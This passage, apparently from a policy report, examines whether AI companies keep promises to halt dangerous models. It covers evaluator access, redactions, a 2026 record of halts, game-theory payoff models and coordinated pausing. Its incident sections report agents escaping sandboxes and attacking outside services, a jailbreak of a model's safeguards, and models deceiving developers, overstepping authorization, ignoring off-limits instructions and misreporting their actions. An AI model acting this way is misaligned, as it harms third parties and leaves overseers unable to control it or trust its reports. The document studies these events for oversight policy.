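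thezvi thinks the assessors are good choices and is glad the work is happening, but says the access is nothing like an employee's. His strongest objection is that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI had included a version of that question in its September priorities, when it asked whether staff followed the conditions of a safety case.

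In a statement that thezvi reproduces, Balesni says that during his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate with the company over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why these talks were happening, since Altman had already promised employee-like access, and says nobody had a good answer. All three dismissed researchers think the November terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants.

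OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can get official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, says the assessors are getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

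ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord. The accord's narrow auditing clause is much easier to satisfy than Altman's promise.

The critics are right that the November terms fall short of employee-like access. The lack of standards may explain why OpenAI started cautiously, but Anthropic, which had no standards to follow either, had given METR broader access a month earlier. The assessments could still find serious problems, as METR and Redwood's two-person pilot did in the summer.

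### What the public gets to read

An evaluator with excellent access can still be unable to show anyone why it reached its conclusions. METR's terms have varied a lot in the past few months, even with the same company.

| Work | What the company can keep out | What the evaluator can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitors, July to August | Sensitive information; the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary | They could not independently disclose redactions |
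| METR on Claude Opus 5.5, September | Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text | METR disclosed this arrangement |
| METR on the speed of Anthropic's research, August to October | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, announced in October | Information in narrow, agreed categories | That it considers a redaction excessive |
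| SecureBio at Anthropic | The whole review, if Anthropic doesn't approve it | Whatever Anthropic approves |
| Apollo at OpenAI, November | Confidential information, and employees' accounts that nobody has confirmed | How redactions and unconfirmed accounts affect its conclusions |

According to CNA, OpenAI received a 61-page report on its monitors, while the public got the summary. It is reasonable to keep some of those pages private, because an attacker or a misbehaving agent could use a detailed list of flaws. But readers should at least be able to find out that something was redacted. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

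The most important test of these terms so far was METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR most of the data METR asked for, but withheld a few items it considered too sensitive and kept particularly sensitive topics out of the interviews. In exchange for this access, Anthropic could redact anything non-public in the report, thezvi explains.

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks to progress. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, and it added a table describing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

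In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would give other companies "a roadmap", and so increase the risk that METR was worried about.

The argument about a roadmap is strong for training methods, which a rival could copy, but weaker for figures that show only how fast Anthropic is progressing. METR said the redactions also limited how it could report its more detailed estimates of the acceleration, and it isn't obvious how much a competitor could learn from those. Without seeing those estimates, readers can't judge whether Anthropic redacted the right material.

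The redactions have already distorted the public debate. Rodriguez describes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which would normally produce a one-time jump in ability. If Ord allows for that jump, the test scores show progress about 1.4 times as fast as before, not twice as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part of its reasoning that Anthropic hadn't redacted.

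Ord and METR could both be right. METR says it took the higher figure more seriously because of evidence it can't show Ord, and he can criticize only the evidence he can see.

According to Rodriguez, Anthropic later revealed more in the latest filing for its planned share sale, which says it has crossed its own threshold for faster AI research. Securities law punishes companies that mislead investors in such filings, so Anthropic had a legal reason to be accurate there that it didn't have when deciding what to redact from METR's report.

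Some evidence could reach a wider group without becoming public. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A second evaluator could also read all 100 pages under the same secrecy rules as METR and say publicly whether it agreed. Rivals wouldn't get the details, and readers would no longer have to rely on one organization's word.

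## When companies have halted and when they have not

Between April and November 2026, AI companies halted, delayed or restricted their strongest models at least eleven times. They mostly acted on problems they had found themselves, often after a model had already caused trouble. The company's own framework clearly required the action in only one case.

| Date in 2026 | What stopped | Why, and who found the problem | How long | Did the company's framework require it? |
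|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | General release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic judged its hacking ability too dangerous | Fable 5, built on its successor, reached the public in June; the Mythos models stayed restricted | No |
| 12 June | All access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Amazon researchers got round Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government acted | 19 days for Fable 5; Mythos 5 returned only to approved organizations | No, the government ordered it |
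| Late June | Wide release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | The government asked for a limited start | An initial period | No |
| July | OpenAI's research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face attack | OpenAI restarted them case by case | Apparently not |
| July to August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | In part, once Astra might be Critical |
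| 7 August | Work on Astra that didn't meet new security rules | OpenAI's tests couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability | Until each piece of work met the rules; Astra's rollout began on 3 September | Yes |
| August | Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and some training | Anthropic's models had broken into real organizations during tests | Several weeks | No known requirement |
| By mid-September | Release of a Muse model from Meta | Meta cited safety and security | Unclear | Unclear |
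| 20 September | Training, testing and internal tool use of OpenAI's most capable models | OpenAI's monitors caught a model reaching the internet | 11 days | Unclear |
| 28 September | Release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's tests found deception and overstepping | No release known | Unclear |
| November | General release of Anthropic's new advanced models | Anthropic wanted to improve safety | No end known | Not under its promises to delay |

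### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without being ordered to. It gave the model only to select companies so they could strengthen their defenses before others had similar tools, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Anthropic's framework didn't require this, because hacking ability alone doesn't trigger its promises to delay. Fable 5, which followed in June, was a version of the newer Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use.

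Days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company cut off all users because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The order gave no details of the security concern, according to a company statement that the programmer Simon Willison posted on his blog (Willison, 2026).

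The concern came from a report by Amazon. Its researchers had asked Fable 5 to look for software flaws in a way that got past the safeguards, and in one instance the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including one of its own and one of OpenAI's, could find the same flaws (The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*). It objected that one narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic argued that if the government applied that standard to everyone, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments" (Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?*).

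Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, but the argument is reasonable, since testers keep finding jailbreaks in released models. The suspension did lead to a better safeguard, a new filter that Anthropic says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also says testers from the Commerce Department's own institute, CAISI, found both the new safeguards and the old ones "extraordinarily strong". If so, it's harder to see why the old ones justified a recall.

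The episode showed that the Commerce Department could use export controls to take a model off the market. Export controls are a crude tool for this, since an order aimed at foreigners also shut out Americans. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) calls the shutdown commercially costly. OpenAI then agreed to a similar government request to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners, but warned that such oversight shouldn't become the long-term default.

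### The Hugging Face attack and the pauses that followed

OpenAI made the Hugging Face attack public on 21 July. Its agents had also got into four other services, which the company didn't name, according to Fortune (2026).

Immediately afterwards, OpenAI stopped running its strongest models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a limited and more secure way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure. Work on products for customers continued throughout.

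The framework probably didn't require the first of these pauses, because OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, High, not Critical. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, admits in *The Defender's Window* that the attack showed the company had underestimated what its models could do in real cyberattacks. The tests that were supposed to trigger the promise to halt had rated the danger too low, and OpenAI learned this from an accident. California's lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment before the attack, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

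On 6 August, after several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability in its Astra model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day, along with a pause in any Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the slowdown, and suggests this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

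The Hugging Face attack makes it hard to tell how much the framework achieved by itself, even though Astra had no part in the attack. Earlier that week, OpenAI staff had told a security conference that the company was already slowing its research to improve security.

Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests. In a headline, ITPro named Irregular, the outside testing firm, as the source of misconfigurations behind incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

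Meta's delay is the least documented. In September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had held back a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He was also suggesting that the industry didn't need to slow down together, so he had a reason to present the delay as proof that companies can restrain themselves.

### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline got limited access to the internet during training and contacted a public chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half more hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

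A month earlier, OpenAI had published a rule for its most serious alerts. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. If OpenAI put this alert in that category, it took several times as long as the rule allowed.

OpenAI then stopped training, testing and internal tool use for its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws that let them do this and found no easy way for agents to escape undetected by its monitors. It resumed on 1 October.

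The pause did some good, since OpenAI found holes that its August improvements had left open. But OpenAI decided by itself when it was safe to restart, and told the public three weeks later in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. By then it had informed more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

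### Why OpenAI released Astra and shelved its successor

OpenAI started rolling out Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical, and two days after confirming that it was. The rollout didn't violate the framework, because OpenAI had decided that its safeguards reduced the risk enough.

Some of OpenAI's evidence was encouraging. In its tests of attempts to get around the model's cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves about one request in twelve for the filters and monitors to catch. OpenAI restricted the most advanced cyber abilities at launch, but it also had commercial reasons to release the model. According to Fortune (2026), it sees sales of AI for cyber defense as a critical source of revenue.

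OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. To test this, it gave models very hard hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol went for the bait in 56% of tests and Astra never did. But in simulations that AISI ran before Astra's public release, Astra carried out an unauthorized attack through open-source software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Astra sometimes invented identities to deceive developers, and in some runs it continued after being told the targets were off limits.

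Both results can be right. AISI counted completed attacks, so a more skilled model could score higher without attempting attacks more often. AISI also ran its tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and Astra may have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation. Still, a claim about the company's most aligned model looks weaker after an outsider has tested a different kind of misbehavior.

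Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, over behavior much like what AISI had seen. The new model sometimes went beyond what users had authorized and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). She also described a trade-off. OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on hard tasks, but a more persistent model can be more inclined to overstep.

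Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original report didn't identify them. Jain's account suggests that OpenAI was at least partly comparing the model with the one it already sold. Such a comparison can stop a company from releasing a less safe model, but it doesn't establish that the earlier model was safe enough.

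It's unclear whether the framework required OpenAI to shelve the model. The framework tracks the dangers of biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, but not deception (OpenAI). However, OpenAI says a model with Critical cyber ability needs safeguards against its own unauthorized actions, and these would be harder to provide for a model that ignores its limits.

### Rushed tests and late reports in 2024 and 2025

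The disputes of the two previous years were mostly about companies that fitted testing around a fixed release date. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had given its testers about a week for GPT-4o and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, but accepted that the launch had been stressful for staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days with its newest models, when it had once given them months.

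Google's case was about reporting safety tests. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available as an experimental model in March 2025 and published the first account of the model's safety tests about three weeks later. In August 2025, according to TIME, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, but Google said it was keeping them.

None of this shows that a company broke a promise to halt, because nobody established that the models had crossed a threshold. But a company that tests in a hurry can avoid having to halt, because it's less likely to find anything that would require it to.

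The most systematic study of the earlier promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It turned the eight White House commitments of 2023 into a detailed scoring guide and graded 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

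A company that guarded its models well but never described how would also have scored zero, so the study partly measures openness. It also can't show whether companies halt when they should, because companies did not promise to halt until the Seoul commitments. The simplest way to check whether companies kept those commitments is to see whether each one published a framework. Ten months after the frameworks were due, METR counted twelve from the twenty signatories.

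### Do the promises explain the halts?

Astra's slowdown in August is the best evidence that the promises work. OpenAI's tests showed that the model might have crossed a threshold set in advance, and the company roughly followed its framework. This led to a delay of several weeks and better safeguards. No company has yet cancelled a model because it crossed a capability threshold.

Most of the other halts had different causes. Four followed incidents in which models broke out of tests or reached systems they shouldn't have. Two came from the government. The reasons for Meta's delay and Anthropic's November pause are too vague to classify.

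Companies often halt after their own systems fail, whether or not outsiders know yet. OpenAI dates its September pause from 20 September, five days before it told the public what had happened. Embarrassment over public incidents explains the events of July and much of August well, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, when no known incident forced it to.

Companies also seem more likely to halt when it costs them little. OpenAI paused training twice, for two weeks and for 11 days, while its products stayed on sale, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra when GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month. The only time a company in the table withdrew a model from public use, the government had ordered it.

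But these halts did disrupt company plans. OpenAI gave up a planned launch the day before its annual developer conference, and the August security work delayed its largest training run. Without figures from the companies, outsiders can't tell whether such disruptions were serious or minor. The cases are also few and close together, and they include only halts that companies chose to disclose or couldn't hide. A company that found something alarming and kept going without telling anyone wouldn't appear in the table.

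### Has an outside evaluator ever stopped a release?

No company is known to have halted because an outside evaluator found a dangerous capability before release. The nearest case came in 2025, when Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo found that the model schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised against deploying it, even inside the company. Anthropic attributed the behavior largely to a training problem it had since fixed, and released a later version. Apollo's advice concerned the model's behavior rather than a capability such as helping to make a weapon, and the system card doesn't describe the advice as causing a delay.

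Other outside findings led to repairs. In July 2025 CAISI discovered two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for a user. An attacker who also tricked the model could have used the flaws to take over the computer session the agent was using. CAISI's demonstration of the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) presents this as an example of outside testing that made a product more secure. CAISI had early access to the product but was attacking the released version when it found the flaws.

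Amazon's researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards after its release. Their report led to the model's suspension, but only after a government order. AISI tested Astra before release, and the release went ahead.

One reason for this record is that the company usually knows first, because it can test a model for months before outsiders see it. Another, former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios, is that companies provide access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". An outside finding may also have contributed to a delay without anyone saying so. When OpenAI slowed Astra, it credited "expert assessments" as well as its own tests, but didn't name the experts.

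## Whether a company has reason to keep its promise

A company gives up little by promising to halt while none of its models is near the threshold that would trigger the halt. Keeping the promise gets expensive once the company has trained a model that crosses the threshold. By then it may have spent billions of dollars, lined up customers and learned that a rival is about to release a similar model.

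*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how the United States could reassure its adversaries about AI, defines a credible commitment as one that those adversaries believe the United States will keep. But people sometimes believe promises that the other side has good reason to break. A stricter test is whether a company would still be better off keeping its promise to halt once a test had found danger. Some leaders would keep the promise even if their company lost by it, but outsiders can't easily tell which ones, and companies change their leaders.

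### What a halt costs and what a breach costs

Suppose a company cares only about money. It will halt if the penalty it expects for breaking its promise, plus its own share of the harm it expects to cause, is greater than the profit it would lose by waiting:

**D × P + S × R × H > L**

| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| D | Chance that outsiders discover the breach | 50% |
| P | Penalty if they do, including fines, lost customers and lost staff | $400 million |
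| S | Share of the harm that the company itself would bear | 10% |
| R | Extra chance of a catastrophe if the company doesn't halt | 2% |
| H | Size of the catastrophe | $100 billion |
| L | Profit lost by halting for 13 weeks | $1 billion |

With these invented numbers, the expected penalty for breaking the promise is $200 million. The expected harm is $2 billion, of which the company bears $200 million. Breaking the promise therefore has an expected cost to the company of $400 million, less than the $1 billion in profit it would lose by halting, so it doesn't halt. Society would be better off if it did, since the expected harm is twice the lost profit.

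Whether the company gains by halting depends most on the lost profit. Halving it closes $500 million of the $600 million gap, while doubling any one of the other terms closes only $200 million. If the company could fix the problem in 5 weeks instead of 13, the delay would cost about $385 million and the company would be better off halting. The record so far is consistent with this, since OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 lasted two weeks and 11 days.

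In this example, a breach would cost the company only $600 million even if outsiders were certain to discover it, so better detection alone isn't enough to deter one. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $1.6 billion. California's maximum fine for a violation is only $1 million, so most of the penalty has to come from customers, investors and staff.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models an extreme version of this penalty, in which nobody adopts the product of a company caught ignoring safety. Mark Zuckerberg similarly argues, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, that companies already have a strong incentive to fix their models because consumers won't buy a dangerous product. This argument is most convincing when the product endangers its buyers. It is less convincing when a model helps one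 user make a biological weapon, because the model may still work well for everyone else who pays for it.

The extra chance of a catastrophe, R, depends on what rivals do. If another company is about to release an equally dangerous model, halting may hardly reduce the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which every competitor would suffer equally from a catastrophe, whoever caused it. The loss then has no effect on the choice between racing and waiting, however large it is. Legal liability could restore some of that effect, because only the company at fault would have to pay.

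### When a rival might carry on

Now suppose two identical companies, A and B, have both promised to halt and both have a model over the threshold. A company that halts alone loses $1 billion, and its rival gains $500 million by taking some of its customers. If both halt, neither can take the other's customers, and the delay costs each only $300 million. Each company that carries on faces the expected penalty for breaking its promise and adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, which costs both companies $200 million.

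The table shows the results for A under a small and a large expected penalty. B's results are the mirror image.

| What happens | A's result if the expected penalty is $200 million | A's result if the expected penalty is $700 million |
|---|---|---|
| Both halt | −$300 million | −$300 million |
| Only A halts | −$1,200 million | −$1,200 million |
| Only B halts | +$100 million | −$400 million |
| Both carry on | −$600 million | −$1,100 million |

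With the small penalty, A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by carrying on whatever the other does, so both carry on and each loses twice as much as if both had halted.

With the large penalty, each company would halt if it were sure the other would, but halting alone would still leave it worse off than continuing. This makes the situation a trust dilemma. Once the expected penalty passes $800 million, each would halt even if the other didn't.

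*Against racing to AGI* (2025) cautions that the order of the outcomes in its payoff table matters, not the exact numbers, and the same is true of the table here. Researchers disagree about which dilemma describes the race between countries. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Katzke and Futerman, as well as Young, argue that it is a trust dilemma, because racing increases the danger of war and loss of control so much that restraint is the only sound choice. That argument is weaker for companies, because a company would bear a smaller share of the harm than a country would.

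A company would also have less reason to break its promise if it gained less by doing so. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) considers having developers share very large profits. In the example with the small penalty, halting would be better for A only if A had to give up more than $400 million of the $500 million it takes from B.

Repeated dealings can also give a company some reason to keep its promise. With the small penalty, A gains $400 million by carrying on while B halts. If B responds by never halting again, A loses $300 million on every later occasion. A therefore does better financially by keeping its promise if each occasion has at least a 57% chance of leading to another, because it can then expect an average of about one and a third or more later occasions. This threat won't deter a company that expects its next model to automate AI research and leave its rivals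 far behind.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes two firms that can change their speed of development at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the leading firm's development gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is low enough, the firms can't sustain a safe pace. If it is high enough, a permanent race is not a stable outcome. In between, racing and keeping a safe pace are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

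The boundaries depend on three quantities:

- *g* is the speed of safety research, as a fraction of the fastest possible AI development.
- *α* is the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability.
- *β* is the rate at which its profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows.

Racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), and it stops being stable when the risk is above (1 − *g*)*α*. In one example, where *g* is 0.5, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, the risk is 0.9. That lies between the boundaries of 0.5 and 1, so either outcome is possible. If the rival always races, a leader that slows down until the rival catches up earns about 1.5% less than one that never slows, which is enough to keep a profit-maximizing firm racing.

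Secrecy makes a safe pace harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead with internal models before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could help by revealing internal progress sooner. But rivals would need to hear what the evaluators found, and Anthropic redacted most of METR's most informative evidence about the company's progress. The analysis also assumes that both firms know how large the risk is, but a company that thinks its rival is exaggerating the danger may keep racing.

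*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants based their choices partly on what their opponent had just done, and that those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. The company in second place may therefore be the most likely to break an agreement, although the participants had much less at stake than a company does.

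### Coordinated pausing

If companies halted together, each would lose less. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), propose a way to do this in five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check the strongest models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and pauses the development and release of similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
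3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards, perhaps with an auditor's help.
5. Work resumes when the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one it failed.

Alaga and Schuett do not specify what counts as failing or which models count as similar, and a company that wanted to keep working would probably dispute both.

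The plan has four versions. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) assesses each under US antitrust law, which bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade.

| Version | How it works | Who enforces it | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers publish test results and face public pressure to pause | Nobody | Little |
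| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract with each other | The other developers, through contractual penalties | Considerable |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer signs with the same auditor, which tells them all when a model fails | The auditor, which also decides when work can resume | Uncertain |
| Legal requirement | The law requires tests and pauses | A regulator | None |

Alaga and Schuett think the law should eventually require pauses, but they find the mutual auditor especially promising because it seems useful and achievable. They admit that developers may not want to give one organization so much power when a pause could cost them billions. In 2023, they also thought that only the team that is now METR could do the job, and METR is still too small to test every developer's models.

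A joint pause raises an antitrust problem because it is an agreement to produce less. American courts usually condemn such agreements without weighing their benefits. Alaga and Schuett reply that companies could make their promises independently, communicate through an auditor, avoid exchanging commercially sensitive information and consult the authorities first. Felstead thinks an independent auditor using objective tests would give companies an argument for a more lenient standard, under which courts weigh benefits against harms.

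Three years later, the question is still open. In September 2026 Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" to let companies have certain conversations about safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, "all of my alarm bells go off" (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law already allows cooperation on safety and offered to meet any company with a concern. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the government's 2014 policy on sharing information about cyber threats doesn't necessarily settle whether companies can agree on the pace of development.

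Outside lawyers disagree too. Clubic quotes John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who says competition economists look first at whether an agreement cuts output, whatever its purpose. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a July bill, would exempt agreements to delay or limit the training or release of AI from antitrust law if their only purpose is to reduce certain security risks. Until Congress or a court settles the question, antitrust law makes it harder for companies to halt together and gives unwilling companies an excuse not to.

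The other main objection is that compliance is hard to verify, because a company could have one model tested and release a different one. Alaga and Schuett suggest comparing the tested and released models' answers to secret questions. A computing provider could also check each model's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model. But companies often update models after release, so someone would have to keep checking.

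A company might break the agreement openly and pay the contractual penalty. To deter this, Alaga and Schuett suggest large penalties tied to revenue, or having cloud providers cut off the company's computing power during a pause. The cloud option would do little to stop a company that owns its data centers.

In 2023 they also considered the fear that a pause would help Chinese companies catch up, and thought it overblown. The fear persists, and according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), Amodei accepts that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how much democracies can slow down.

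### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies can make promises that depend on each other without negotiating a full agreement. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' commitments, recommends such promises for steps that would be costly and ineffective if one company took them alone. It says the company should promise to act if it gets assurance that all the other leading developers will too, and should explain what would count as assurance.

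Several AI companies could each sign a promise to halt that takes effect when the last named rival signs. This would work like an assurance contract, in which people contribute only if enough others do. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) cites Kickstarter as an example of such a contract.

A conditional promise would solve the problem in the example with the $700 million penalty, because each company wants to halt if the other does. It would fail with the $200 million penalty, where A does better by carrying on once B has halted. The condition protects a company from halting alone, but it doesn't remove the temptation to cheat. The promise can also fail if a single important rival refuses to sign.

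OpenAI's charter contains an early conditional promise to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start helping it if the project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead points out that the charter doesn't define which projects qualify or what counts as close, so it would be hard to show that OpenAI had broken the promise.

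Anthropic's current promise to match its competitors' precautions is more detailed, but it applies only if every competitor with a "highly capable" model has strong safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that Meta, by contrast, promised in its 2025 framework to stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat, so Meta might no longer have had to stop if a rival's model already posed the same danger.

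### What could raise the cost of breaking a promise

A company can make its promise more credible by arranging to lose more if it breaks the promise, or by giving up the power to break it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) credits the economist Thomas Schelling with showing that limiting one's own options can be an advantage.

A board or trust could hold the power to stop a model. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve certain risk reports, but it can't stop the board from dropping a promise, because the board only has to consult it before changing the policy. Even a board with full legal power may be unable to use it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, but he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. That dispute wasn't about a promise to halt, but it showed how hard it can be for directors to overrule a popular chief executive.

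Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that before a company acts on an important decision, it should record who made the decision and who objected. An executive named in the record might hesitate to override a warning that a committee would ignore. But the record changes little unless someone can act on it.

Contracts could let customers cancel or investors demand their money back if a company broke its promise. But the largest known contracts give a company reason to break it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Much of that is in commitments lasting years, so the company needs continuing revenue. Investors in a public company can sue over misleading statements about its safety policy, but that gives them little protection if the company openly changes the policy.

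An insurer could charge more, or refuse cover, if a company released a model above a threshold. Nuclear power is a partial precedent, because US law requires reactor operators to carry liability insurance but caps what they owe after an accident. AI insurers would also have to price cover for catastrophes that have never happened.

Liability directly raises the share of the harm that the company bears. California is trying to impose it by suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but the outcome is uncertain. Courts usually act after the damage is done. A company also can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of a $100 billion judgment deters a developer with $5 billion in assets less than its size suggests.

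Staff can penalize a company much sooner. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said the AI companies were "gambling with our lives". One resignation attracts attention but doesn't stop a training run. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed a public statement on pacing development, which Fudenberg and Koh describe as a call for the US government to support an international effort. If that many employees had promised to leave when their employer broke a specific commitment, the threat would have been much harder to ignore. But staff who own shares would lose money by carrying it out, and they might also fear leaving the work to less careful people.

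A breach is easier to see when a company has published its triggers in advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such promises "if-then commitments", because a specified test result leads to a specified response. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare them to the rules that stop trading on a stock exchange when prices move too fast. US exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts is similarly specific.

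OpenAI and Anthropic have more control over when they halt than traders do. Each company interprets the test results and can rewrite its threshold, while traders in a crash can't change the rule that halts trading when the index falls 7%, or argue about whether it has really fallen that far.

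## How an outsider could check that a halt has happened

When an AI company halts a training run, the only sign outside the company may be a post on its own blog. A penalty for breaking a promise to halt won't deter a company if nobody can tell that it broke the promise.

A company that says "We have halted" may be claiming up to five things. Each claim needs its own evidence, and some may be true while others are false.

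| Claim | Best evidence | Who could hold it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company reported the bad test result | Dated records of every test run | The company; outside evaluators, for their own tests | The company leaves out some runs, or never runs the test |
| Customers can't use the model | Attempts to buy access; service and billing records | Customers, cloud providers, the company | A few customers keep access under private contracts |
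| Staff don't use it | Access logs and interviews | The company and its staff | The logs miss some activity, or staff use a nearly identical version |
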